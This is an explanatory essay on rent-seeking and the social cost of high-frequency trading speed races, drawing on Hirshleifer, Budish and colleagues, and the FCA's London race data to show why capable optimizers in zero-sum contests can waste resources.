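# Capable AI in zero-sum contests: what high-frequency trading shows about the social cost of winning

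## What makes winning costly to society?

In a zero-sum contest, the prize is fixed, so whatever one side gains another loses. Examples include two heirs disputing a will and two traders on opposite sides of a bet. The contest creates nothing, yet the contestants spend money, skilled labour and equipment on winning it, and when one side gets a better lawyer or a faster machine, the other tends to do the same. Economists began to analyse this waste formally in the late 1960s. These losses matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because people can use a very capable system in such a contest as easily as for useful work. Researchers have measured them best in high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within tiny fractions of a second.

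One piece of that trade runs between Chicago and New Jersey. An exchange near Chicago trades a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and exchanges in New Jersey trade shares in a fund that tracks the same index. When the Chicago price moves, the New Jersey price follows a few thousandths of a second later, and a trader who hears of the move first can trade in New Jersey before the price there catches up. In 2011 and 2012, many companies planned chains of radio towers between the two places to get the news sooner. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013) reconstructed fifteen of the routes from government licence records. Jefferson Microwave's route had 20 radio links and covered 1,195 kilometres, while SW Networks' had 77 links and covered 1,340 kilometres. At $250,000 a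 link, the top of the paper's range, the first would cost about $5 million and the second about $19 million. The cheaper route was also faster, by roughly a thousandth of a second.

Both routes carried the same public news, and a millisecond could decide which firm profited from it, since the first to arrive takes the profit. That profit is the private return to winning. The social return is everyone's gains minus everyone's costs. The winner's profit came from somebody who sold at the old price, so it adds nothing to the total. The New Jersey price would have caught up a moment later anyway. If a price one millisecond fresher helps nobody else, the social return on the two routes is a loss of their entire cost, about $24 million.

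The money also did not buy a lasting lead. *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2020) found nine connected networks on the main Chicago–New Jersey path in April 2020, and the fastest two were about 0.4 millionths of a second apart. SW Networks was still among the nine but was the slowest.

### Rents and the pursuit of them

Two people who bet $10 on a coin toss play a zero-sum game. If each first spends $3 worth of time and petrol getting there, they go home $6 poorer between them, and the game is negative-sum. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides, and that no one pays for, such as smoke from a factory. Each new radio route had an externality because it made the slower routes less valuable, and its builder had no reason to count that loss.

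Economists use "rent" to mean income above what is needed to get a useful service provided. In an Econlib entry, David Henderson gives the example of a man who earns $150,000 in a job he would keep for anything over $130,000. The other $20,000 is rent, because he would do the work without it. Rent-seeking means spending effort or resources to capture such income without producing anything in return, as when a steel company spends $1 million lobbying for limits on foreign steel. Gordon Tullock described the idea in 1967, and Anne Krueger named it in 1974. Henderson would prefer the term "privilege seeking", because most economists have governments and lobbyists in mind when they say "rent-seeking". But the same logic applies without a government, wherever people can improve their chances of getting a prize by spending.

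Rent dissipation is the share of a prize's value that the contestants together spend trying to win it. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, illustrates it with ten rivals for a prize of $100,000. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so each is willing to spend up to $10,000. If they all spend that much, the winner comes out $90,000 ahead, but the group has spent the full $100,000 and dissipation is complete. If each spent $4,000, dissipation would be 40%. Tollison thinks partial dissipation describes the real world better than complete dissipation.

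### Transfers and waste

The main distinction is between a transfer, where money or goods change hands, and waste, where labour, equipment or computing power gets used up. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, explained it through theft. When a thief steals a radio, it moves from one house to another, and counting only the radio, society is no poorer. But the chance of stealing radios draws people into thieving and leads householders to buy protection. The social cost of theft is what those hours and materials could otherwise have been used for.

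Posner applied the same reasoning to monopoly. Economists had treated the extra money that customers pay a monopolist as a transfer, so they didn't count it as a social cost. But if firms compete to become the monopolist, and each spends until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, the contest turns the whole transfer into a social cost and the winner earns only a normal return. Modest profits in an industry are therefore not evidence that its firms spend little on such contests. Posner criticized earlier estimates of the cost of monopoly because they were based on unusually high profits.

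Competition can waste physical resources. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974) describes countries that hand out import licences in proportion to the size of each firm's factory. A firm with idle machines may rationally expand its factory anyway, because a bigger factory brings more licences. If the total number of licences is fixed, the extra capacity produces nothing and only changes who gets the licences.

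Bribes are a harder case, and economists have disagreed about them. Tollison counts a bribe as a pure transfer, because the official gets the money, the briber gets the favour, and no resources are used up. Krueger argued that if some government posts bring in bribes, people will compete for those posts by taking extra years of education or by waiting unemployed for an opening. This competition may use up a lot of resources even if the payment itself uses up none. Trading profits work in the same way. The money a fast trader takes from a slow one is a transfer, but the towers and the engineers' years of work are resources used up in competing for it.

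How much of that cost counts as waste depends on the alternative. Tollison gives the example of a lock, which is a sensible purchase in a town with burglars and is wasteful only if there is an achievable arrangement in which people wouldn't need it. For the radio towers, the alternative would be a stock market in which traders gained nothing from being a millisecond faster.

### Foreknowledge and discovery

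Traders paid for the towers to get information sooner. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that having more information sooner does not necessarily benefit society. The paper distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing slightly earlier something that everyone is about to learn anyway, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding out something that would have stayed unknown unless someone investigated it, such as whether a certain alloy is possible.

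His argument about foreknowledge rests on a small model. Everyone in a community owns 100 units of corn today and will own 200 units next year if conditions turn out well, or 80 if they turn out badly. Everyone puts the chance of a good year at 60%. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim to one unit that pays out only in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim that pays out only in a bad year costs 0.5. Since everyone is alike, nobody has a reason to trade at these prices.

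One person secretly learns that next year will be good. Her 80 bad-year claims are worthless, but only she knows it, so she sells them for 40 units of today's corn and uses the proceeds to buy 133 more good-year claims. She ends up with 333 units next year instead of 200, and her neighbours end up with correspondingly less. If a forecaster instead tells the whole community, the price of bad-year claims drops to zero at once and everyone eats the 200 units they would have eaten anyway. Hirshleifer therefore concluded that the community should pay nothing for the forecast.

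The informed person can do even better by staking everything she owns on good-year claims at the old price, making the news public, and then selling part of her holding at the new price. Hirshleifer calculated the results for both kinds of year, using a standard measure of satisfaction in which each extra unit of corn adds a little less than the one before.

| Who knows in advance | Corn next year, if good | Corn next year, if bad | Expected satisfaction |
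|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 80 | 9.54 |
| Everybody | 200 | 80 | 9.54 |
| One person, who swaps her worthless claims | 333 | 200 | 10.21 |
| One person, who also speculates | 333, plus 67 more today | 200, plus 150 more today | 10.88 |

Nobody in this model produces anything, so Hirshleifer went on to add production. In the new version, each person can give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 extra units next year, but must first choose between a crop that yields in good years and one that yields in bad years. At the going prices, everyone plants for a bad year. A public forecast of a good year now has real value, because each person switches crops and has 2.5 more units to eat. Secret knowledge of the same fact is worth 137.5 units to the person who has it, or 55 times as much. She doesn't switch crops, because the bad-year crop still sells for more at the old prices.

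Foreknowledge is useful to society when it reaches people in time to change what they make or build, but the private reward for having it first can be far larger than the benefit to society. Updating a share price one millisecond sooner, for example, would probably not change what happens in any factory or research project.

An inventor who trades on early knowledge of how an invention will change prices can make much more than the invention is worth to society, or much less, because the trading profit has no necessary relation to the invention's social value. Eli Whitney, for example, spent years failing to enforce his 1794 patent on the cotton gin, but he was also the first person in a position to know that cotton land was about to change in value. Hirshleifer therefore did not conclude that discovery is underpaid and foreknowledge overpaid, even though discovery adds something the world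 would otherwise lack.

Disagreement makes overspending worse. Hirshleifer imagined a horse race that costs $100 to run and yields $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. An owner who expects to make $90 by betting on his own horse would not pay for the race alone, but several owners, each equally sure of his own horse, would share the cost.

Hirshleifer's model differs greatly from a real stock exchange because it assumes perfect markets, in which everybody can trade instantly and at no cost. He remarked in passing that information that improves an imperfect process of exchange might well benefit everyone. Real exchanges are imperfect, so the model's answer of "none at all" is a starting point for judging fast trading and may not be the right conclusion.

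### The vocabulary of a stock exchange

Most modern exchanges run on a limit order book, a standing list of offers to buy and sell. The exchange's computer matches incoming orders with these offers one at a time. An offer to buy is a bid and an offer to sell is an ask. If the best bid for a share is $49.99 and the best ask is $50.01, the two-cent gap is the bid-ask spread. Traders often state such gaps in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. On a $50 share, a basis point is half a cent, so this spread is four basis points.

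An investor who buys 1,000 of these shares and immediately sells them loses $20. The money goes to liquidity providers, also called market makers, who post standing offers so that others can trade whenever they like. This service is useful, but providing it is risky. If news raises the share's value to $50.10, anyone who reaches the exchange before the liquidity provider withdraws the old ask can buy 1,000 shares at $50.01 and gain $90 at the provider's expense.

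In a limit order book, fast traders can earn a rent from news that they all see at the same instant, because the computer processes messages one at a time and somebody's message is always first. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, describe this as the logical extreme of Hirshleifer's foreknowledge. Hirshleifer's informed trader at least knew something that others did not.

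High-frequency trading, or HFT, is automated trading in which reaction times of thousandths to billionths of a second matter. HFT firms usually hold what they buy only briefly. Laughlin and his co-authors cited estimates that HFT made up between 50% and 80% of the volume on American stock exchanges, though fewer than 2% of registered trading firms practised it.

### How much of the effort is useful?

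An HFT program is a narrow example of a capable optimizer, a system (now usually an AI) that is very good at finding actions that raise a score or advance a goal someone has given it. "Capable" describes how well the system reaches that goal. Whether its success benefits anyone else depends on the contest it is in.

Few real contests are purely zero-sum. Tollison finds some benefit in each of several contests that look wasteful. For example, siblings competing for an inheritance look after their parents, and children who dream of professional basketball get exercise. He doubts that private competition generally produces rent-seeking costs at all. That conclusion seems too quick, because his examples show only that the effort does some good, not that it does enough to justify the resources people put in. Hirshleifer's horse race had a benefit too, and so did the radio towers. According to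 Bhattacherjee and colleagues, better radios developed for traders have helped bring connections to rural areas.

The profits from trading on information can attract too few people to gather it, or too many. The economist John Cochrane, in a passage reproduced in *The Social Cost of Finance* (2013), observed that traders move prices against themselves as they buy, so they never collect the full value of what they know, and too few people may gather information. But the first to use a piece of information takes all the profit from it, which draws in too many people, and Cochrane called it a waste to bring news to market a few minutes early. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) list policy proposals that address each problem, including subsidies for acquiring information and taxes on trading, and add that the effects of such policies on welfare remain largely unexplored.

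*The Social Value of Financial Expertise* (Kurlat, 2019) estimates that in junk bond underwriting, which brings risky company debt to market, an additional dollar of private gain from expertise came with only 16 cents of gain to society. A firm will keep hiring analysts until the last dollar it spends on them brings in just a dollar. At that point, about 84 cents of the dollar is lost to everyone else. The estimate applies to the next analyst hired, and the first one in that market may be worth far more to society than the salary.

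## How does a race for speed arise in a stock market?

High-speed traders often compete over a price change that all of them can see. Budish and colleagues give an example from 9 August 2011. At 1:51:39.590 p.m. Chicago time, the S&P 500 future jumped by about 2.5 index points, while the price of the fund that tracks the same index did not change. One share of the fund follows a tenth of the index, so each share was now worth about 25 cents more than its quoted price.

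News of such a jump takes about four milliseconds to reach the exchange in New Jersey, even at the speed of light. When it arrives, the liquidity providers' computers send messages to cancel their old offers to sell the fund and post higher ones. At the same time, rival firms try to "snipe" the old offers by sending orders to buy. The snipers get nothing if the cancellation reaches the exchange's computer first, but if a sniper's order gets there before it, the provider has to sell at a price that every firm in the race knows is too low. The successful sniper also sells the future in Chicago, which locks in the gap between the two prices whatever the index does next.

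A provider with equipment as fast as anyone's still loses most of these races, because it is one firm against many. If N firms are equally fast and one of them owns the outdated offer, the other N − 1 all try to buy it, and one of them succeeds with probability (N − 1)/N, or four times out of five when there are five firms.

Races would happen even if every exchange shared one building, because each security has its own limit order book and nothing moves two books at exactly the same time. Home Depot and Lowe's, two home-improvement chains, both trade on the New York Stock Exchange. In 2011 the correlation between their price movements was 0.61 over a minute but only 0.008 over a millisecond, where 1 would mean they moved perfectly in step.

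Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, lists other kinds of race. Traders compete to be the first to buy a fund on one exchange and sell it on another, or to react to public news such as a Federal Reserve announcement. They also race for the front of the queue when a price changes, because exchanges fill offers at the same price in order of arrival.

### Why investors pay for sniping

Budish and colleagues' 2015 model has one security and a public signal of its value, which jumps at random moments. Investors with no private information arrive at random to buy or sell one share. Trading firms are always present and all see the signal at the same time. The security is worth exactly what the signal indicates, and anyone can sell it for that amount at no cost.

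These assumptions remove the usual reasons for a bid-ask spread. Providers take no risk by holding shares, and they never deal with a customer who knows more than they do. Competition still doesn't eliminate the spread, because a provider that charged none would lose money to snipers at the jumps and earn nothing in between.

Any firm can choose to post offers or to snipe, so in equilibrium the two must pay equally well. The provider collects half the spread from each investor and loses (N − 1)/N of the races. Each sniper wins 1/N of them. Setting the two incomes equal makes the fractions add up to one, and N drops out:

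λ_invest × h = λ_jump × Pr(J > h) × E(J − h | J > h)

Here λ_invest is the number of investors who arrive per day, h is the half-spread, λ_jump is the number of jumps per day and J is the size of a jump. The left side is what investors pay. The right side is the total prize in the races: the number of jumps, times the chance that a jump exceeds the half-spread, times the average excess when it does. Jumps smaller than the half-spread add nothing to the prize, because an offer that is out of date by less than the half-spread is not worth sniping.

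Suppose that 100 investors a day each trade one share, and that the share's value jumps by 11 cents ten times a day. The equation becomes 100h = 10(11 − h), which gives a half-spread of 1 cent. Investors then pay a total of 100 cents a day, which equals the winners' total from ten jumps worth 10 cents each. The table shows what five equally fast firms would earn at this half-spread and at two others, in cents per day before equipment costs.

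| Half-spread | Provider collects from investors | Provider loses to snipers | Provider's income | Each sniper's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 84 | −34 | 21 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 72 | 128 | 18 |

One cent is the only amount at which no firm wants to switch roles. At half a cent, nobody would want to post offers. At two cents, every sniper would rather be the provider and would offer investors a better price to take over that role.

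Sniping makes large trades especially expensive. A sniper takes everything on offer at an outdated price, but only some investors want more than one share. If 20 of the 100 investors want a second share, a provider who offers it earns the half-spread h from 20 customers but faces the same ten jumps. The provider breaks even when 20h = 10(11 − h), so the half-spread on the second share is about 3.7 cents. Providers therefore offer fewer shares near the best price than they would without sniping.

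### Why firms keep buying speed

If being fast costs each firm 20 cents a day, the five firms in the example break even. With only four, each would earn 25 cents and a fifth would join. A sixth would bring everyone's income down to about 17 cents, so it stays out. The model's second condition, which follows from free entry, is that the number of fast firms times the cost of speed equals the sum that investors pay. The firms spend all 100 cents on speed, so dissipation is complete. Competition turns the investors' money from a transfer into a cost, as Posner argued it does with monopoly profits.

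Without free entry, the firms would keep some of the money. If only three firms could get the equipment, they would spend 60 cents a day on it and keep 40 as profit. Investors would still pay 1 cent a share.

Now suppose that all five firms switch to machines that react twice as fast and cost the same. Each firm still wins one race in five, and investors pay the same as before because reaction time isn't in the equation for the half-spread. Cheaper equipment doesn't help investors either. If it costs 10 cents a firm, ten firms enter and together still spend 100 cents. But on a day with 20 jumps instead of ten, the half-spread rises to about 1.8 cents and the prize to about 183 cents, enough to support nine firms.

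The five firms would do better if they all agreed to stop buying speed. Being equally slow, each would still win a fifth of the races and would keep its 20 cents. But a firm that broke the agreement could spend 20 cents on speed, win every race and collect 100 cents. Its rivals would then have to buy speed too or earn nothing, and soon all five would break even again. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has reason to do something that leaves them all worse off if they all do it.

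Investors would gain nothing from such a truce. Equally slow firms would still snipe, so the half-spread would stay at 1 cent and the firms would keep the savings. Budish and his co-authors therefore want exchanges to change how they process orders, for example by holding an auction every tenth of a second, so that sniping is no longer profitable.

The model covers only the part of the spread that comes from sniping. Real spreads also compensate providers for the risk of holding shares and for losses to better-informed customers. Budish and colleagues argue that sniping keeps spreads wider than necessary, not that spreads are wider now than before electronic trading. Their conclusion that spending on speed is pure waste depends on the model's assumption that everyone learns the new value for free, which means that faster trades reveal no new information.

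### Chicago to New York

In 2010 Spread Networks completed a fibre-optic cable between the Chicago and New York markets. It ran almost straight, whereas older cables followed railway lines and went around mountains. The cable cost about $300 million and cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. One industry observer said that firms trading in both markets had to be on the line "or they're dead". Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, cites reports that trading firms paid up to $300,000 a month for access.

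Three milliseconds can hardly affect anyone's view of what a company is worth. As Budish points out, companies report quarterly earnings once every 8 billion milliseconds, after the market has closed. The cable was valuable because it let traders win races, but it was soon too slow to do so. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through glass, and microwave links cut the round trip to 10 milliseconds, then 9, then 8.5, close to the minimum of about 8 set by the speed of light.

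To find out how this affected profits, Budish and colleagues searched the exchanges' records of every change in the order books for the future and the fund from January 2005 to December 2011. They looked for moments when the two prices were far enough apart for a trader to buy one, sell the other and make a guaranteed profit. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds by 2011. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points throughout, or roughly 0.8 cents per share of the fund. The number of opportunities rose and fell, almost entirely because of changes in market volatility.

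The two prices also came to move together over shorter intervals. In 2005 the correlation between their movements reached 0.5 only over intervals of 2,627 milliseconds, and by 2011 it did so over 142 milliseconds. Faster traders had shortened the discrepancies between the prices but had not eliminated them, as the correlation at one millisecond was still close to zero in 2011.

Competition normally shrinks an easy profit until little is left, because rivals offer customers a better deal. In this market a firm beats its rivals by reaching a price gap first, which doesn't make the next gap any smaller. The model predicts this too, since the prize depends on how often and how far prices jump. However, the evidence covers only one pair of securities and ends in 2011. It shows the size of the prize but not how much of it firms spent on equipment, so level profits are consistent with a wasteful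 race but also with winners spending little and keeping most of the money.

In their 2013 draft, Budish and his co-authors put the profit from this trade at about $75 million a year. The Spread Networks cable cost four times as much, so this trade alone could not have paid for it quickly. But traders could use the cable for many other trades. There are similar opportunities between gold futures and gold funds, and between Treasury bonds and their futures. The draft suggested that the total across all such trades was in the billions. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) later estimated about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets.

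### From milliseconds to nanoseconds

Firms can save little more time on the long routes, but they also race inside the exchanges' own buildings, where they rent space for their computers. Deutsche Börse's *25 Years of IPO* dates this arrangement, called co-location, to about 2006 for banks and brokers. Firms there compete over nanoseconds, or billionths of a second. Light travels about 30 centimetres in one nanosecond.

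Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives measurements from Eurex, the company's futures exchange in Frankfurt. The exchange's equipment limits the fastest possible reaction to a market message to 2,787 nanoseconds. For the most active products, around ten firms react in under 2,830 nanoseconds, within 43 nanoseconds of that limit. To keep the race fair, Deutsche Börse has equalised its customers' cables to within 35 centimetres, a difference of 1.75 nanoseconds, and it plans to reduce the difference further. When two messages reached the same network switch more than three nanoseconds apart, the later one never overtook the earlier.

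Some firms save time through "speculative triggering", which means starting to send an order before they have read the whole market message they are responding to. The price and quantity in a message can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after its first bit, so the firm begins sending its order at the first bit and reads the rest while transmitting. If the message turns out to be uninteresting, the firm changes the order's destination mid-transmission. Eurex created a special address for these unwanted orders in July 2020, and its switches discard whatever arrives there. Fewer useless orders now reach the trading system, but the number of discarded messages has kept growing.

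Speculative triggering led to a public dispute in 2025. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, complained to Eurex and to regulators that some rivals were sending millions of malformed data packets to keep their connections ready. According to Mosaic, these firms could save time by reusing the start of a packet as the start of a real order. The Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding Over a Way To Save 3.2 Billionths* gives Mosaic's estimate of the saving as about 3.2 nanoseconds, roughly a millionth of what the Spread Networks cable saved. Mosaic claims that the firms made hundreds of millions of dollars this way, and Eurex calls the claims baseless.

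If Mosaic is right, the prize has stayed large while the winning margin has shrunk a millionfold, as one would expect from the model. But Mosaic competes with the firms it accuses, and its figures vary. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that Mosaic's laboratory tests showed a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds and a fourfold increase in the chance of being first, but reports a cost to other traders of at most €100 million. A court in Wiesbaden rejected Mosaic's case on procedural grounds without ruling on the allegations.

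Eurex then told its clients that from 20 April 2026 its limit of 30,000 messages per second on each connection would cover malformed packets too. Traders told Global Trading that this would shut the technique down. Eurex said it was not prohibiting anything, only clarifying how it enforces its existing limits.

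## How much does the speed race cost, and who pays?

Budish and his co-authors estimated that the S&P 500 trade was worth $75 million a year, but that figure covers only one pair of securities, and nobody knew what all the similar trades were worth together. Other researchers counted the times when an American share had different prices on different exchanges. They could not tell which of these gaps lasted long enough for a trader to exploit, so their counts give only an upper limit on what traders could have earned.

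Public data leave out most of a race. An exchange publishes every offer, cancellation and trade that changes its order book. When five firms race for one outdated offer, the record shows the winner's trade, which looks like any other, but not the four orders that arrived too late to change the book. Aquilina and colleagues found the losers by studying the messages that traders and the exchange send each other, including those that report a failure.

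### How to identify a race

A sniper usually sends an "immediate-or-cancel" order, which the exchange must either fill at once or discard. If the offer has already gone, the exchange replies that the order has expired, which shows that the sniper lost the race. A provider who loses the race, by trying to withdraw an offer that someone has just taken, gets a reply that it is too late to cancel.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator where Aquilina and O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to obtain the messages from the London Stock Exchange. The roughly 2.2 billion messages cover all the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest companies on the British market, over nine weeks from August to October 2015. Their time stamps come from the outer edge of the exchange's network, beyond which traders' spending on speed can't make a message travel faster.

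A cluster of messages counts as a race if it meets four conditions. At least two participants must act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. Either all of them must be trying to take the standing offer, or some must be trying to take it while others try to cancel it. At least one must succeed and at least one must fail. Finally, they must act at the same time, which is hard to define because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant.

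The study therefore tested whether the second participant could have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message and send out the result, and even the fastest trader needed another 29 to respond. If the second message arrived sooner than that, its sender could not have known about the first, and both were probably responding to the same outside news. This window averaged about 200 microseconds, and the study capped it at 500.

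Very few such clusters would occur by chance. The study found 537 races a day in an average FTSE 100 share (the FTSE 100 is the largest 100 of the 350). If messages had arrived at random, two relevant ones would have come within 500 microseconds of each other about four times a day, or about 13 times if the whole day had been as busy as its busiest half-hour.

### What the races were worth

Each FTSE 100 share had about one race a minute, while shares in the 250 smaller companies averaged 70 races a day each. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived later won because the exchange's equipment handled it slightly faster. The races in an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of trading volume.

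The study valued each race by comparing the price in it with the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask ten seconds later. The average gain was about half a tick (the smallest price step the exchange allows) per share, or a little under £2 per race. About a fifth of races showed a loss after one second. Firms were therefore racing on signals that were usually but not always right, whereas in the model of Budish and his co-authors everyone learns the new value exactly.

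On an average day there were about 71,000 races, worth £132,000 in total. The "latency arbitrage tax" is the total value of the races divided by the value of all shares traded. It was 0.42 basis points, or about £42,000 for every £1 billion traded. Dividing by only the value of trading outside races gives 0.53 basis points.

Daily race profits rose with trading volume, which alone accounted for 81% of their variation. The tax was also somewhat higher in volatile markets, rising from an estimated 0.40 basis points on a calm day to 0.50 on a very volatile one. Both results fit the theory, in which the prize grows with the number and size of price jumps.

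### How race losses reach investors

The effective spread is the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint at that moment. It measures what an investor pays to make one purchase or sale immediately. Price impact is how far the midpoint then moves in the direction of the trade, measured here over ten seconds.

Suppose the midpoint for a share is £100 and someone buys from a liquidity provider at £100.03, an effective spread of 3 basis points. If the midpoint is £100.05 ten seconds later, the price impact is 5 basis points, and the provider has sold the share for two pence less than it is now worth. These are roughly the average figures for races in FTSE 100 shares. Outside races, the price impact was slightly smaller than the effective spread, so providers made a small profit.

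Providers can stay in business only if their other customers make up for what they lose in races. Divided over all the trading outside races, the prize comes to the 0.53 basis points given above, which is 17% of the average effective spread of 3.17 basis points. The study therefore estimates that the cost of liquidity, meaning what investors pay to trade immediately, would fall by 17% if nobody could snipe.

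The estimate assumes that competition would force providers to pass on the whole saving and that they could quote any price. Where the spread is already as narrow as the tick size allows, investors would instead find more shares available at the same price.

The study also found that price impact in races is about a third of the effective spread. This is easy to confuse with the tax, which is about a sixth of the spread. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), for example, describes the half-basis-point tax as a third of the spread. The price-impact figure is larger because it includes the full 5 basis points by which the price moves against the provider in a race, without subtracting the 3 the provider has already received.

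### Who takes and who provides

Six firms won 82% of the races in FTSE 100 shares. They also sent the first losing message in about 85% of the races, so they were mostly racing one another. Four of the six mainly took other people's offers, while the other two also posted many of their own.

| Participants | Races won | Share of race volume taken | Share of race volume provided |
|---|---|---|---|
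| Four fast firms that mainly snipe | 54% | 57% | 11% |
| Two fast firms that do both | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| Everyone else | 18% | 21% | 58% |

In the most common kind of trade in a race, which made up 34% of the volume, one of the four snipers took an offer from a participant outside the top six. These slower participants tried to cancel in fewer than 8% of the races involving their offers, compared with 35% for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that a slower participant has already received notice of the sale by the time it realizes its price is wrong.

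Speed gave providers little protection. The top six lost an average of 1.70 basis points on offers that others took from them in races, compared with 1.93 for everyone else.

In the original model, fast firms post all the offers, but the spread would be the same if slow firms posted some of them. In the earlier example with five fast firms, a provider collected 100 cents a day from investors, lost 80 to snipers and spent the remaining 20 on speed. A slow provider would lose every race, so it would lose all 100 cents to snipers, but it would spend nothing on speed. It would also break even, and investors would still pay a half-spread of 1 cent.

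Some of the losers may be investors themselves. In about 12% of races, someone had improved the best price on offer within the previous 100 microseconds. This fits a theory by Li, Wang and Ye in which a large investor's trading program posts a generous offer and fast firms rush to take it, even though no news has arrived. The slower participants provided 71% of the volume in these races. An investor who loses such a race pays the fast firm directly rather than through a wider spread.

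### How firm is the $5 billion?

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" scales up its London results to about £60 million a year for the whole British stock market. It then applies the tax of 0.42 basis points to the roughly $114 trillion traded on the world's stock exchanges in 2018, which gives $4.8 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy and volatile, its estimate is $6.5 billion to $7 billion.

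Chicago Booth's *How to Calculate How Much High-Frequency Trading Costs Investors* compares the $5 billion with the total value of the world's shares, $95 trillion. The cost is about 50 cents a year for every $10,000 of shares. A household that buys a fund and holds it for decades has little to worry about, but a large fund that trades constantly pays much more than the average. Michael Lewis's bestseller *Flash Boys* (2014) called the market "rigged", while the head of a lobby group for high-frequency traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Aquilina and his co-authors think their results partly support both views.

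The estimates depend heavily on how close together messages must be to count as a race. The table gives results for all 350 shares.

| Longest gap between messages (microseconds) | Share of volume in races | Tax on all volume (basis points) | Cut in the cost of liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.26 | 9% |
| Main method, about 200 on average | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
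| 500 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 0.68 | 35% |
| 3,000 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

A window of 3,000 microseconds (three milliseconds) captures races between firms with less evenly matched equipment. It also gives a trader ample time to see someone else's trade and respond, so some apparent races may not be races. The main method avoids that mistake but misses races in which the losers sent no message because they could see they had lost. Stricter definitions of a race also lower the estimates. If a race must have at least three participants, the implied cut in the cost of liquidity is 10%. If at least one participant must try to cancel, the number of races and the harm to liquidity both fall to about 30% of the main estimates.

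Across these definitions, the worldwide total for 2018 runs from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This range reflects only uncertainty about what counts as a race in London, and other markets may differ. About $2.8 billion of the main estimate comes from the three largest American exchange groups, whose messages the authors never saw. The United States had 16 exchanges trading the same shares, and a price move on one could make offers on the others outdated, so the London rate may be too low for America. On the other hand, some of the trading volumes include opening and closing auctions, which the authors would have preferred to leave out.

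The industry objected to the extrapolation as well. Kirsten Wegner of the Modern Markets Initiative, the same lobby group, criticised the study for basing a worldwide estimate on a small set of British data, according to *Ultrafast Trading Costs Stock Investors Nearly $5 Billion a Year, Study Says*. That criticism is fair for the worldwide figure, which is best read as an order of magnitude, but it doesn't apply to the London results, which are based on every message about 350 shares. Wegner also said that the study ignored how much automation has saved investors. Those savings matter for judging fast trading as a whole, but investors could have gained from automation and still be paying for sniping.

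The data are now 11 years old, but *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, from October 2026, still relies on them. Newer studies of public data suggest that races continue, but cannot measure their cost. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) found that about 25% of order-book events came too soon after the previous event to be a reaction to it. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, examined more than a year of trading in Nasdaq-100 futures on CME, the Chicago futures exchange. The closest 1% of consecutive transactions were no more than 0.18 microseconds apart. When a transaction followed a trade within 16 microseconds, it was another trade 12% of the time, compared with 2% when the gap was between 100 and 1,000 microseconds. This would be expected if several firms were responding to the same news, but Maciejewski points out that the public feed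 can't show how much of the activity is racing because it leaves out the losers.

The $5 billion also leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options, many of which move closely together, which creates many opportunities for sniping. The available figures for these markets are much weaker. For example, Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports Mosaic's claim that its rivals' technique at Eurex had cost other participants €75 million, which Eurex denies.

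The worldwide total also excludes dark pools, private trading venues that do not display offers and often take their prices from a public exchange. If the public price changes and the dark pool is slow to update, a fast trader can deal there at the old price. In an FCA study, Aquilina, Foley, O'Neill and Ruf (2016) estimated the potential profit from such trades in British dark pools at about £4.2 million a year, roughly 7% of the later estimate for races on the British stock market.

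### How much of the prize do firms spend?

The $5 billion is the total at stake in races before subtracting the cost of competing. Nobody has measured how much of it firms spend on speed and how much they keep. In the first version of their study, from January 2020, Aquilina and colleagues list what firms spend the money on: microwave links, undersea cables, specialised chips, fast data feeds, space on the roofs of exchanges and, perhaps most importantly, skilled people. Virtu, one of the few trading firms that publish accounts, paid an average of about $445,000 per employee in 2018, and the accounts of Jump Trading's European arm imply about $557,000. But these employees also do other work, such as running the programs that provide liquidity, so only part of their pay is a cost of racing.

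With free entry, firms would spend the whole prize on speed. Six firms dominate in London, so entry may not be free and they may keep some of the prize. Their dominance doesn't prove this, since six firms can outspend one another as readily as a larger number can.

Part of what a trading firm spends can also be someone else's profit. If an exchange charges $100,000 for a fast connection that costs it $20,000 to supply, $80,000 is a transfer to the exchange, and society loses only the $20,000 worth of equipment and labour. The yearly waste from races in shares could therefore be well below $5 billion even if the trading firms spent everything they won, and investors would pay just as much.

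## What does society gain from fast trading?

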